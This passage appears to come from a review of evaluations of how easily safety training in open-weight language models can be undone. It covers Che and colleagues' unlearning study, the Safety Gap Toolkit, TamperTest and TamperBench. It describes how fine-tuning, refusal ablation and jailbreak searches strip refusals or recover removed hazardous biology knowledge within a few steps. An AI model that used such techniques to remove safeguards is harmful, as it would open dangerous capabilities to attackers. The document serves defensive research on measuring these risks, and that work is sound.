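Most of the damage is to fluency. TAR lost 0.38 in utility, of which 0.33 came from MT-Bench and 0.05 from the two multiple-choice tests together. If TAR had kept the original model's MT-Bench result, its unlearning score would have been about 0.82. Instead, its MT-Bench/10 result fell almost to 0.1, which is Che and colleagues' baseline for a model that answers at random. They also read some of the answers and found the writing poor. GradDiff had the same problem, with 0.13 on MT-Bench/10 and an unlearning score of 0.17.

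A model that guessed every answer would have an unlearning score of about −0.06, since it would lose slightly more utility than dangerous knowledge. TAR's score of 0.09 is much closer to that than to the 0.73 to 0.96 scored by the six methods that left the model usable.

### What the attacks recovered

The unlearning score describes a model before any attack. The table also shows the accuracy that Che and colleagues measured after the most successful prompt attack and after the most successful tampering attack, using each method's highest-scoring checkpoint.

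| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
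| GradDiff | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Most of these methods would have looked effective if tested only with prompts. The best prompt attack gained 2 points or less against five of the eight methods, and its largest gain was 14 points, against ELM. Even a small gain may not come from hidden knowledge. Prompts also raised the accuracy of the original model, which had never unlearned anything, by 5 points, so they may partly have made models better at taking the test.

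Tampering recovered more than 30 points of accuracy against every unlearning method that preserved the model's general ability. It restored about 70% of the lost accuracy for RMU and all of it for ELM, which had the second-highest unlearning score. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. RR looked nearly ideal before the attacks, but it regained 40 points.

Che and colleagues say that these reversals took at most 16 fine-tuning steps, although a few of their nine runs were longer. One run, of a single step, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

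That run is also the study's best evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. It used 64 biology passages classed as non-hazardous in WMDP, or about 33,000 tokens at most. The training probably unblocked existing knowledge, as with the harmless examples that Łucki and colleagues used.

TAR was the only method that withstood fine-tuning. Only one of the nine runs raised the model's accuracy by more than 10 points. Che and colleagues call this resistance "unremarkable" because TAR had damaged the model so badly. A model that can barely write is of little use to anyone, including an attacker, so a developer would have no reason to release it. The result doesn't show whether a version of TAR that kept the model fluent would resist fine-tuning equally well.

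The table shows a gain of only 8 points for TAR, even though one run gained more than 10, probably because the researchers averaged some of their results. They ran the biology fine-tuning attacks on two sets of text, one hazardous and one not, and report averages across both. Real attackers would keep their best run, so the tampering column may understate what fine-tuning can recover. Some of the prompt results may also be understated, because the researchers averaged over versions of GCG and AutoPrompt.

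### Tampering as a guide to prompt attacks

For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. They conclude that testers can use fine-tuning to estimate the damage prompts could do, and that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The comparison seems fair in some respects, since it included five prompt attacks and only two fine-tuning methods, and the gradient searches among the prompt attacks used far more computing than fine-tuning.

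However, each prompt attack had to use the same addition to the prompt for all questions, whereas real attackers can write a new prompt for each one. PAIR was designed to do this too, so Che and colleagues had to modify it. The change made the results easier to interpret but probably weakened the attack.

The estimate can also be far too high. Fine-tuning raised RR's accuracy by 40 points, while prompts raised it by 2. If a company offered this model only through a chat window, the fine-tuning result would correctly show that the model still had the knowledge, but would greatly overstate how easily users could extract it with these prompts.

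Weaker forms of tampering were more useful for telling the models apart. Models that were more vulnerable to embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. A tester could therefore use harmful fine-tuning to estimate the worst case, and one of these weaker attacks to judge which of several models is more vulnerable to prompt attacks.

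Che and colleagues report p-values near zero for these correlations but warn against treating them as a formal test. A p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation this strong if no relationship exists, and the usual calculation assumes independent data. Eight successive checkpoints from one training run are likely to resemble each other, and the 65 models come from only eight methods, so they carry less information than 65 separately built models would.

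#### The UK AISI tests

All five prompt attacks were public, and a new one might behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supplied another attack. Among the authors, only those affiliated with AISI knew how it worked, so the others could not have chosen their methods to suit it.

Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. It fell short on five, compared with one previously, so it was still a good cautious estimate but not a strict upper limit. The correlations were weaker than before, though pruning and benign fine-tuning still tracked the attack's success.

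AISI also supplied a different test of dangerous biology knowledge. Models that did well on WMDP-Bio tended to do well on it too, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean that the two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 that they show no such pattern). To see whether tampering results added any information, Che and colleagues predicted each model's AISI score from its ordinary WMDP-Bio accuracy, then checked whether the success of tampering explained the errors in those predictions. For most attacks the relationship was weak, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again the exceptions. So a tampering result on one test may help predict how a model responds to a new prompt attack on that test, but it is a poorer guide to how the model will do on a different set of questions.

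### Three components

Principal component analysis shows about how many numbers are needed to summarize a model's resistance to the eleven attacks. One number would be enough if models that resisted one attack always resisted the others equally well, while all eleven would be needed if the attacks had nothing in common. The analysis finds the weighted combination of the eleven results that varies most from model to model, then the combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Each combination is called a component.

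Che and colleagues put the gains in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and subtracted each column's average from its entries. They then multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. Because variance depends on squares, this weights each model in proportion to its score, which keeps broken models from shaping the result. For example, the best RR checkpoint counts almost eleven times as much as the best TAR checkpoint.

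Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If the eleven attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have accounted for about 27% (3/11), or somewhat more by chance in a sample of this size. In a talk about the study, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) takes the result as evidence that different attacks exploit some of the same mechanisms inside a model.

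The evidence for a shared mechanism is indirect, though. Two attacks can succeed on the same models for different reasons, for example because an unlearning method has several separate weaknesses. The calculation, as Che and colleagues describe it, also doesn't rescale the columns, so attacks whose results vary more contribute more to the total variation. Fine-tuning gained up to 47 points against the best checkpoints, while prompts gained at most 14. A few components could therefore explain most of the variation mainly by describing the fine-tuning results well.

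Correlations between individual prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so a tester who has tried one learns relatively little from another. Pruning and benign fine-tuning behaved much like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. Fine-tuning on biology text differed from the other attacks, and the first component mostly reflects this difference. LoRA and full fine-tuning differed from each other more than prompt attacks differed from latent perturbation, which suggests that the variety of attacks in a test matters as well as the number.

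### Predicting the worst prompt attack

Testers never have every attack that someone might use later. Che and colleagues simulated this by using the results of a few attacks to predict how well the best prompt attack would do on each model. They used linear regression, which makes each prediction from a weighted sum of the known results. To make the test realistic, they left out all the models from one unlearning method when fitting the weights, predicted the results for those models, and repeated this for every method. They also withheld one prompt attack at a time from the inputs. There were six prompt attacks, including AISI's.

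Predictions based on four attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. The share of the variation that the predictions explain (the square of the correlation) therefore rises from about 59% to 69%.

Part of this improvement may come from reporting the best set of attacks in each category, because allowing tampering gives far more sets to choose from. With one prompt attack withheld, the five that remain form only 5 possible sets of four. Adding the six tampering attacks raises that to 330. The best of 330 sets will usually beat the best of 5 to some extent, even if tampering adds no real information.

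The researchers believe that the experiment understates the value of tampering. Results from the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlated at 0.88, so when one was withheld, the other could largely replace it. A new prompt attack might resemble none of the known ones, and a tester would then need more information from other sources, such as tampering. This argument is reasonable, but the data can't settle it because the study includes no prompt attack that differs so sharply from the rest.

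The study's five best sets of three attacks each contained at least one tampering attack. This is weaker support than it sounds, because 200 of the 220 possible sets contain one, so five sets picked at random would all contain one about 62% of the time.

Tampering did not consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks. Other prompt attacks predicted it best. Che and colleagues suggest this is because prompt attacks work in such similar ways, whereas tampering finds weaknesses that prompts reach only in the worst case. If so, a developer who wants to know how well a model resists ordinary jailbreaks should keep testing it with jailbreaks.

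### The refusal experiment

After testing models trained to forget something, Che and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on nine models that differ in how readily they refuse. One was the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and seven were versions that other people had trained to refuse harmful requests more reliably, some of them using RR and TAR. The ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with everything. The researchers attacked each model and scored its answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for full compliance.

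At least one attack worked on every model built to refuse. Fine-tuning was among the most effective attacks, though it used at most 64 examples and 16 steps. On eight of the nine models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning increased compliance more than the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was the uncensored model, which presumably had few refusals left to remove.

This time, the researchers found no clear correlation between success with tampering and success with prompts, which they attribute to the small number of models. With nine data points, two unrelated measurements will show a correlation stronger than 0.67, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, so only a very strong relationship could be distinguished from chance. A single unusual model, such as the uncensored one, can also change the correlation a lot. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts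 the correlations among the 65 unlearned models.

Three components explained 96% of the variation here, compared with 89% for unlearning. But a high figure is easier to reach with only nine models, because they can produce at most eight components however many attacks there are.

The researchers then tried Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. The success of the tampering attacks correlated with Cascade's success. Fine-tuning generally did better than the five simpler prompt attacks, but not better than Cascade. In his talk, Casper says that fine-tuning is empirically at least as good as any other way of bringing out a harmful capability. The Cascade result is a counterexample to the broadest reading of that claim, as are the five models on which AISI's attack did better than fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning might have closed the gap, but the experiment did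 not test this.

### Limits and evidence from other models

Che and colleagues name their reliance on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a limitation. Using one model let them compare many methods closely, but other models may respond differently. The limitation also applies to the refusal experiment, where all nine models were versions of the same one. The researchers add that it isn't yet clear how to turn such test results into practical recommendations.

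Che and colleagues also could not explain why some unlearning is harder to reverse. They briefly tested whether robustness was related to the rank of a model's activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions the activations use. They compared the rank before and after unlearning, on text about the removed subject. Contrary to their expectation, the difference did not show how robust the unlearning was. Without an explanation, there is no strong reason to assume that the same methods would perform in the same order on another model.

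Work on other models supports part of the study. Łucki and colleagues' results with Zephyr-7B show that the quick reversal of unlearning isn't specific to Llama. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are much more resistant, which fits the view that quick reversal depends on the knowledge still being in the weights.

The comparison between tampering and prompts is harder to repeat because it requires running both kinds of attack on dozens of models, preferably from several families. TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, gives researchers a common way to run the tampering attacks on other models, but they would have to add the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues have published their 64 checkpoints and full results, so anyone can check the analysis or try a new attack on the same models. An attack that works differently from GCG and the other prompt searches would be especially informative, because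 the predictions have not yet been tested on one.

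## Two toolkits that give a single score: Safety Gap and TamperTest

Che and colleagues reported 715 attack results, too many for a developer to use easily when deciding whether to release a model. The Safety Gap Toolkit and TamperTest each reduce a tampering test to a single score by multiplying two rates. The Safety Gap Toolkit multiplies a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject by its willingness to help with harmful requests, so a high score is bad. TamperTest multiplies the model's ignorance of the dangerous subject by its general ability, so a high score is good.

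### How the Safety Gap Toolkit works

The Safety Gap Toolkit evaluates a model as its developer released it, removes the safeguards by fine-tuning or refusal ablation, and evaluates it again. For fine-tuning, Dombrowski and colleagues supply two kinds of data. A set of 51 harmful requests with compliant answers represents an attacker who wants to remove the model's refusals. Two sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless answers represent accidental tampering by a developer.

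Each evaluation measures accuracy, compliance and quality. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For compliance, the tested model responds to 1,111 dangerous open-ended requests, and StrongREJECT's scoring model judges whether it complied. For quality, Claude 3.5 Haiku grades the tested model's answers to 100 trivia questions.

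Dombrowski and colleagues made their own set of dangerous requests because existing sets mostly concern ordinary crime. They had a language model write questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, then used a classifier to discard the safe ones. They published the questions without answers.

The main score, effective dangerous capability, is accuracy times compliance:

E = A × C

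The safety gap is how much this score rises when the safeguards are gone:

G = E(after) − E(before)

Dombrowski and colleagues use harmless questions to measure a model's knowledge and dangerous ones to measure its willingness to answer, then multiply the results. A more direct test would put realistic dangerous questions to the model and compare its answers with ones written by experts, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers.

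Here is an example with invented numbers. A released model answers 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly and complies with 4% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, it answers 69% correctly and complies with 90%.

E(before) = 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.028

E(after) = 0.69 × 0.90 = 0.621

G = 0.621 − 0.028 = 0.593

#### Reading answers from probabilities

Multiplying the two rates makes sense only if accuracy doesn't also depend on willingness. Suppose the invented model refused half of the WMDP questions and the test marked every refusal as wrong. Its measured accuracy would be 35%, and E would count its refusals twice. Once fine-tuning had removed the refusals, measured accuracy would rise to 69%, which could be mistaken for biology knowledge gained from the attack.

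Models rarely refuse WMDP questions, which are mostly harmless in themselves, but the toolkit guards against refusals anyway. It calculates how likely the model's first token is to be A, B, C or D and records the most likely letter as the answer, rather than letting the model write one. If a model gave a 90% probability to a word that begins a refusal, 6% to B, 2% to C, and 1% each to A and D, the toolkit would record B.

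This lets testers compare a model's knowledge before and after tampering. However, a model can get credit for picking the right letter even if it could not explain the answer in a sentence.

### The gap by model size

Dombrowski and colleagues tested two families of open-weight chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The table shows their biology results, where "fine-tuning" means training on the 51 harmful examples. The gaps come from multiplying the published rates, which are rounded to two decimals, so the last digit of each gap may be slightly off.

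| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning | Compliance after ablation | Gap, fine-tuning | Gap, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.51 | – | −0.15 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
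| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – | 0.65 | – |

Neither attack changed the Llama models' accuracy by more than 1 point. The safeguards had suppressed compliance without removing the models' knowledge, as expected from refusal training. The study included no models with unlearning or tamper-resistant safeguards, and Dombrowski and colleagues say it is unclear how large the gap would be for such models.

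The Safety Gap paper concludes that the gap widens as models get larger. This is broadly right, since the largest model in each family has a much wider gap than the smallest, but the gap doesn't widen at every step. Llama 3.1 8B has a larger gap than Llama 3.3 70B under both attacks, and Qwen2.5 72B's gap is no larger than the 32B model's. The biology compliance rates come from 283 requests, so a rate near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The fall from 0.53 to 0.49 between the 8B and 70B Llama models could therefore be due to chance, though the fall under ablation is less likely to be.

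The 70B model has a smaller gap because it complied with 18% of the requests before tampering. An earlier version, Llama 3.1 70B, complied with 39%, and its fine-tuning gap was only 0.34, about the same as the 1B model's. In the Qwen family, the fine-tuning gap grew by 0.59 between the 1.5B and 32B models. More than half of that growth came from better refusals in the larger model, as the released model's score fell by 0.34, from 0.50 to 0.16. The tampered model's score rose by 0.25, from 0.53 to 0.78.

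A developer can therefore widen the gap by improving a model's refusals, without making the tampered version any more dangerous. Conversely, a negative gap doesn't mean that a model is well protected. Qwen2.5 0.5B has a negative gap because it already complied with 74% of the requests, and fine-tuning made it both less compliant and less accurate.

E(after) is more useful than the gap for deciding whether to release weights, because it describes the model an attacker would end up with. After fine-tuning, the Llama models scored 0.33, 0.47, 0.53, 0.64 and 0.68, from smallest to largest. These scores support the concern about larger models better than the gaps do.

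The chemistry and cybersecurity results follow a similar pattern but are lower, mainly because the models knew less about these subjects. The fine-tuning gap grew from 0.21 for the 1B Llama model to 0.59 for the 405B model in chemistry, and from 0.20 to 0.51 in cybersecurity.

#### The 405B model

The Safety Gap toolkit removes a model's safeguards on a single machine, and with eight H100 graphics processors it can handle up to about 300 billion weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model that size takes up 600 GB of the machine's 640 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 405B would need 810 GB, so Dombrowski and colleagues could not use the toolkit to tamper with it. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a post introducing the tool, they report testing its training code on models with up to 70 billion weights and its evaluation code on models with up to 405 billion.

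For the 405B model, they wrote separate fine-tuning code that stores each weight in one byte, and used the toolkit only to evaluate the result. The separate code also attached LoRA's added matrices to more parts of each layer than the toolkit did for the other models, so this model differs from the others in more than size. They didn't manage to produce a good refusal-ablated version, so the table has no ablation result for it.

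The only evidence that Llama's fine-tuning gap keeps widening beyond 8B comes from the 405B model, which the researchers tampered with in a different way. Without that model, the gaps are 0.32, 0.45, 0.53 and 0.49, with no growth beyond 8B. The rise in E(after) with scale depends less on the 405B model, since that score had already risen from 0.53 to 0.64 between 8B and 70B.

### What the Safety Gap score leaves out

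Two different models can have the same score. If one answers 60% of questions correctly and complies with 90% of requests, and another answers 90% correctly and complies with 60%, both score 0.54. The second is arguably more dangerous, because knowledge is harder to add than compliance, so it helps to look at both rates, which the toolkit also reports. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem in TamperBench by scoring harmful compliance and general ability separately.

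Multiplying the two rates also assumes that knowledge and compliance are unrelated. Suppose a model can correctly answer half of all dangerous questions and complies with half. Its score is 0.25, but the share of questions it would answer both willingly and correctly could be anywhere from 0, if it refuses exactly the questions it can answer, to 0.5, if it refuses only those it can't. The toolkit can't determine the actual share because it measures the two rates on different questions. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP, the score overestimates what they can do for an attacker.

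Guessing inflates the score as well, especially for small models. After refusal ablation, Llama 3.2 1B answered 36% of the cybersecurity questions correctly and complied with 71% of the cyber requests, for a score of 0.26. A model that got 25% by guessing and complied equally often would score 0.18, about 70% of Llama's score. Even a model without the relevant knowledge may get more than 25%. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions, apparently by picking up clues in the options.

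The toolkit also measures quality, but Dombrowski and colleagues leave it out of the product. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's quality rating from 0.93 to 0.70, while refusal ablation left it at 0.92. Including quality as a third factor would lower the 8B model's score from 0.53 to 0.37 after fine-tuning, but only from 0.73 to 0.67 after ablation. Ablation would then look like a considerably stronger attack than fine-tuning.

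Including quality in the score would also strengthen the finding about scale. The fine-tuned 1B model had a quality rating of 0.58 and the fine-tuned 405B model 0.92. The larger model's score is twice the smaller model's when quality is left out, and would be more than three times as high if it were included. Trivia is an imperfect guide to quality, though, since a model could answer trivia poorly and still explain a laboratory procedure well, or the reverse.

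Poor-quality answers can also distort the compliance rate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Changing the judge or the prompt set could even change the paper's conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning.

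One of the toolkit's results is worth checking in this way. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% of the biology requests after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, but with only 73% after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful ones. This is surprising because the harmless examples include harmful requests with safe answers, many of them explicit refusals. Other studies have found that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the result may well be real. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether the model was giving useful help or the judge was mistaking confused text for compliance.

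### How TamperTest works

The Safety Gap Toolkit evaluates a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed wanted to know what happens during the attack, because a model that keeps its safeguard for 400 training steps is much harder to tamper with than one that loses it in 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. They presented TamperTest at ICLR's 2026 workshop *Catch, Adapt, and Operate*. The call for papers allowed exploratory and unfinished research, so it would be unfair to expect TamperTest to be as thorough as a full conference paper.

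The imagined attacker wants to recover dangerous biology knowledge that a developer has removed, and fine-tunes all the model's weights to do it. TamperTest runs four versions of this attack, which differ in their training text:

- biology papers
- computer-generated conversations about biology
- the hazardous biology passages that accompany WMDP
- harmless text at first, with a switch to harmful text partway through.

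Each attack lasts 500 steps. TamperTest evaluates the model at the start and after every 100 steps, using 100 fixed questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. Safety, S, is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability, K, is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions) and ARC (school science). The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, adds up their product over an attack of T steps:

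TRI = ∫ S(t) × K(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Dahlgren and Muhamed must have divided this integral by the number of steps, which makes the TRI the average of S × K during the attack. Their printed scores run from 0.145 to 0.358, but if S × K stayed at 0.3 for all 500 steps, the integral as written would be 0.3 × 500 = 150.

Another example with invented numbers shows the advantage of testing along the way. Two models both have a capability of 0.60 throughout, and safety falls from 0.75 to 0.40 in both. Model A keeps its safety until step 400 and loses it by step 500. Model B has lost it by step 100. The products at the six test points are:

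Model A: 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.24

Model B: 0.45, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24

Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area by 500 gives:

TRI(A) = 100 × (0.45/2 + 4 × 0.45 + 0.24/2) / 500 = 0.429

TRI(B) = 100 × (0.45/2 + 4 × 0.24 + 0.24/2) / 500 = 0.261

Testing only the start and end would show no difference between them. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety and capability at each point before averaging. They say that averaging each one first would let a model score well by being safe early in the attack and capable late in it, without ever being both at once.

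However, TamperTest's test points are far apart for this kind of attack. The first test after the start comes at step 100, but in the eleven-attack study, 16 steps or fewer were usually enough to reverse unlearning. A model that lost its safeguard at step 10 could therefore get the same score as one that lost it at step 90.

### The ranking of eleven models

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eight ordinary chat models and three versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences. The eleven-attack study also included RR and TAR, as well as LAT (latent adversarial training) combined with RMU.

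| Rank | Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | RR | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
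| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, may owe its first place to high-quality synthetic training data. They see no link between size and tamper resistance, since the 1.7B version of Qwen3 beats both the 0.6B and the 4B versions. Among the three defences, they find that LAT best balances safety and general ability, while TAR gains safety by severely damaging the model's general ability.

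### Testing the TamperTest score

#### The score of a random guesser

A model that picks answers at random is useless, so one might expect it to score close to 0. With four options per question, it would get 25% right on every test:

S × K = 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

This is higher than TAR's score and almost the same as that of Llama 3.2 1B, so real scores have to be compared with 0.19. The top of the scale is effectively 0.75, because a model that knew nothing about dangerous biology and answered every other question correctly would still guess some of the WMDP answers correctly.

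#### Knowledge and resistance

Dahlgren and Muhamed define a tamper-resistant model as one that needs extensive fine-tuning to recover removed knowledge. Nobody had tried to remove knowledge from the eight ordinary models. Their scores depend heavily on how much biology they knew to begin with, which may explain the puzzling results about size.

If a model has the same accuracy, x, on the dangerous and general questions, and the attack doesn't change it, its score is (1 − x) × x. This is 0.19 for a model that guesses (x = 0.25), rises to 0.25 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0.19 at x = 0.75. A medium-sized model would therefore score higher than both a smaller one with low general accuracy and a larger one with high accuracy on the dangerous biology questions, even though all three resist tampering equally well. The order of the Qwen3 models fits this pattern.

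Very knowledgeable models can't score well on TamperTest. Llama 3.1 405B answered 85% of the biology questions correctly in the Safety Gap tests. With that accuracy, it could not score above 0.15 on TamperTest, even if its general ability were perfect and nobody had tampered with it. Such a low score could be defended as a measure of how dangerous the model is, but not of how well it resists tampering. Subtracting the level before the attack, as the safety gap does, would show what the attack changed.

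RR raises a similar problem. The model card for *Llama 3 8B Instruct RR*, the version named in TamperTest's example configuration, describes a safeguard against generating harmful content and doesn't mention removing biology knowledge. A model with this safeguard may be working as its developers intended when it answers harmless WMDP questions correctly, but TamperTest would lower its safety score for those answers. The eleven-attack study, by contrast, trained its own RR models specifically to forget biology.

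#### LAT and the undefended model

LAT scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, a difference too small to support Dahlgren and Muhamed's claim that LAT outperforms this baseline. With 100 questions, an accuracy near one half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If a model has safety of 0.53 and capability of 0.60, which multiply to about 0.32, a change in safety of about 0.008, less than one question in 100, would change its score by 0.005. All the models answered the same questions, so some of the random error cancels out in a comparison, but hardly enough to make such a small difference meaningful.

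The two models also have different bases, since LAT was added to Llama 3 and the undefended model is Llama 3.1, a later version with different training. The ranking includes no undefended Llama 3 8B, so even a large difference in score would not show how much LAT, RR or TAR contributed.

Dahlgren and Muhamed also checked how much the scores change with batch size, the number of examples per training step. They report a score of 0.314 for Llama 3.1 8B with a batch size of 8, as in the main tests, and 0.292 with a batch size of 4. The 0.314 differs slightly from the 0.316 in their ranking. They consider the change of 0.022 between batch sizes small compared with the range of 0.145 to 0.358 across all the models, and conclude that the ranking is robust.

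That conclusion holds for the extremes. The change is far too small to move Phi-3 to the bottom, and Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the leading models also stayed ahead under all four attacks. But 0.022 is more than four times the difference between LAT and the undefended model, and larger than seven of the ten differences between neighbours in the ranking. At 0.292, the undefended Llama would fall below RR. Third to fifth place are best treated as a tie, perhaps along with second and sixth.

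#### TAR and unreadable answers

TAR comes last on either of its two reported scores, 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the text. The difference is not explained. The text gives TAR an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144, so it answered about 8% of the WMDP biology questions and 14% of the general ones correctly. A model that had merely lost its knowledge would get about 25% on both by guessing.

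The most likely explanation is that TAR often failed to produce an answer that the software could read. TamperTest runs on Inspect, an open model-testing framework maintained by UK AISI. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's multiple-choice procedure has the model write its answer. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a missing answer counts as 0 by default. If TamperTest used these defaults, a model that guessed on a third of the biology questions and wrote nonsense on the rest would score about 8%. The nonsense would raise its measured safety, because TamperTest treats every wrong answer on WMDP as a sign of safety.

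TAR's average safety multiplied by its average capability is 0.132, which is lower than both printed scores. The average of the products can be higher than the product of the averages only if safety and capability tend to rise and fall together during the attack, but unreadable answers would push them in opposite directions. Something else may therefore have changed as well, or one of the printed figures may be wrong. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, claims that the method preserves harmless abilities, so it would be worth finding out how much of the collapse comes from the scoring.

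A similar question applies to the undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 73% of the biology questions correctly in the Safety Gap tests, both before and after harmful fine-tuning. At that accuracy, its safety would be 0.27, which is also the highest TamperTest score it could get. Its actual score was 0.316, so its average accuracy on TamperTest was at most 68%, and closer to 47% if its capability was around 0.60. Some of this difference could come from the small sample of questions, damage from 500 steps of training, or unreadable answers, which the Safety Gap Toolkit avoids by choosing the most likely letter.

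TamperTest's users could count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If unreadable answers became more common as an attack went on, part of the measured safety would come from the model's failure to follow the answer format, and an attacker could still get the knowledge out by asking in a different way.

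## TamperBench and its nine attacks

The damage a tampering attack does depends on its settings, such as the size and number of training steps, so badly chosen settings can make a fragile model look resistant. TamperBench tries 40 combinations of settings for almost every attack and reports the most harmful result that leaves the model's general ability largely intact. It reports harmfulness and ability separately. Hossain and colleagues published an extended version of their study, with stronger attacks than the first, at the data-mining conference KDD 2026.

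### An earlier tool for fine-tuning services

TamperBench grew out of *SafeTuneBed*, a smaller tool by some of the same researchers that deals with companies' fine-tuning services. A company that runs such a service has already trained its model to refuse harmful requests. That training is expensive, so the company doesn't repeat it for each customer and relies on the refusals surviving whatever the customer uploads. Of 24 defences published in a single year, researchers had tested more than 60% each on a combination of datasets that no other defence shared.

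The tool offers seven ordinary fine-tuning tasks, including classifying film reviews, summarising dialogues and writing database queries. It can mix harmful examples into any of them. A demonstration on Llama-2-7B-chat compared harmless data with data that was 5% or 30% harmful.

Without a defence, the model failed to refuse 13% of harmful requests after harmless training, and over 62% when 30% of the data was harmful. Lisa, a defence that alternates the customer's examples with safety examples, limited the rise to between 17% and 49%. Vaccine, which prepares the model by disturbing its embeddings during safety training, helped when 5% of the data was harmful but gave little protection at 30%. After training on harmless data, the model failed to refuse up to 39% of harmful requests with Lisa, compared with at most 25% with Vaccine or no defence. A company whose customers are mostly honest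 might therefore be better off without Lisa.

These percentages count every answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even gibberish. *SafeTuneBed* partly corrects for this with a second score, in which a language model rates the harmfulness of a sample of answers from 1 to 5. *SafeTuneBed* also uses one fixed group of training settings per task. TamperBench instead scores answers with StrongREJECT and searches for effective training settings.

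The two tools also emphasise different defences. A company that runs its customers' training can use Lisa, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. TamperBench therefore concentrates on defences that a developer builds into the model before release.

### How a run works

The tester chooses a model and an attack. TamperBench measures the untouched model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. It then runs 40 trials. In each trial, it attacks a fresh copy of the model using different attack settings and measures both scores again.

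The settings include the size of each training step, the number of steps and the format of the conversations in the training text. For LoRA attacks, they also include the size of the added matrices. Optuna, a search program, picks the settings for each trial based on the results of earlier ones.

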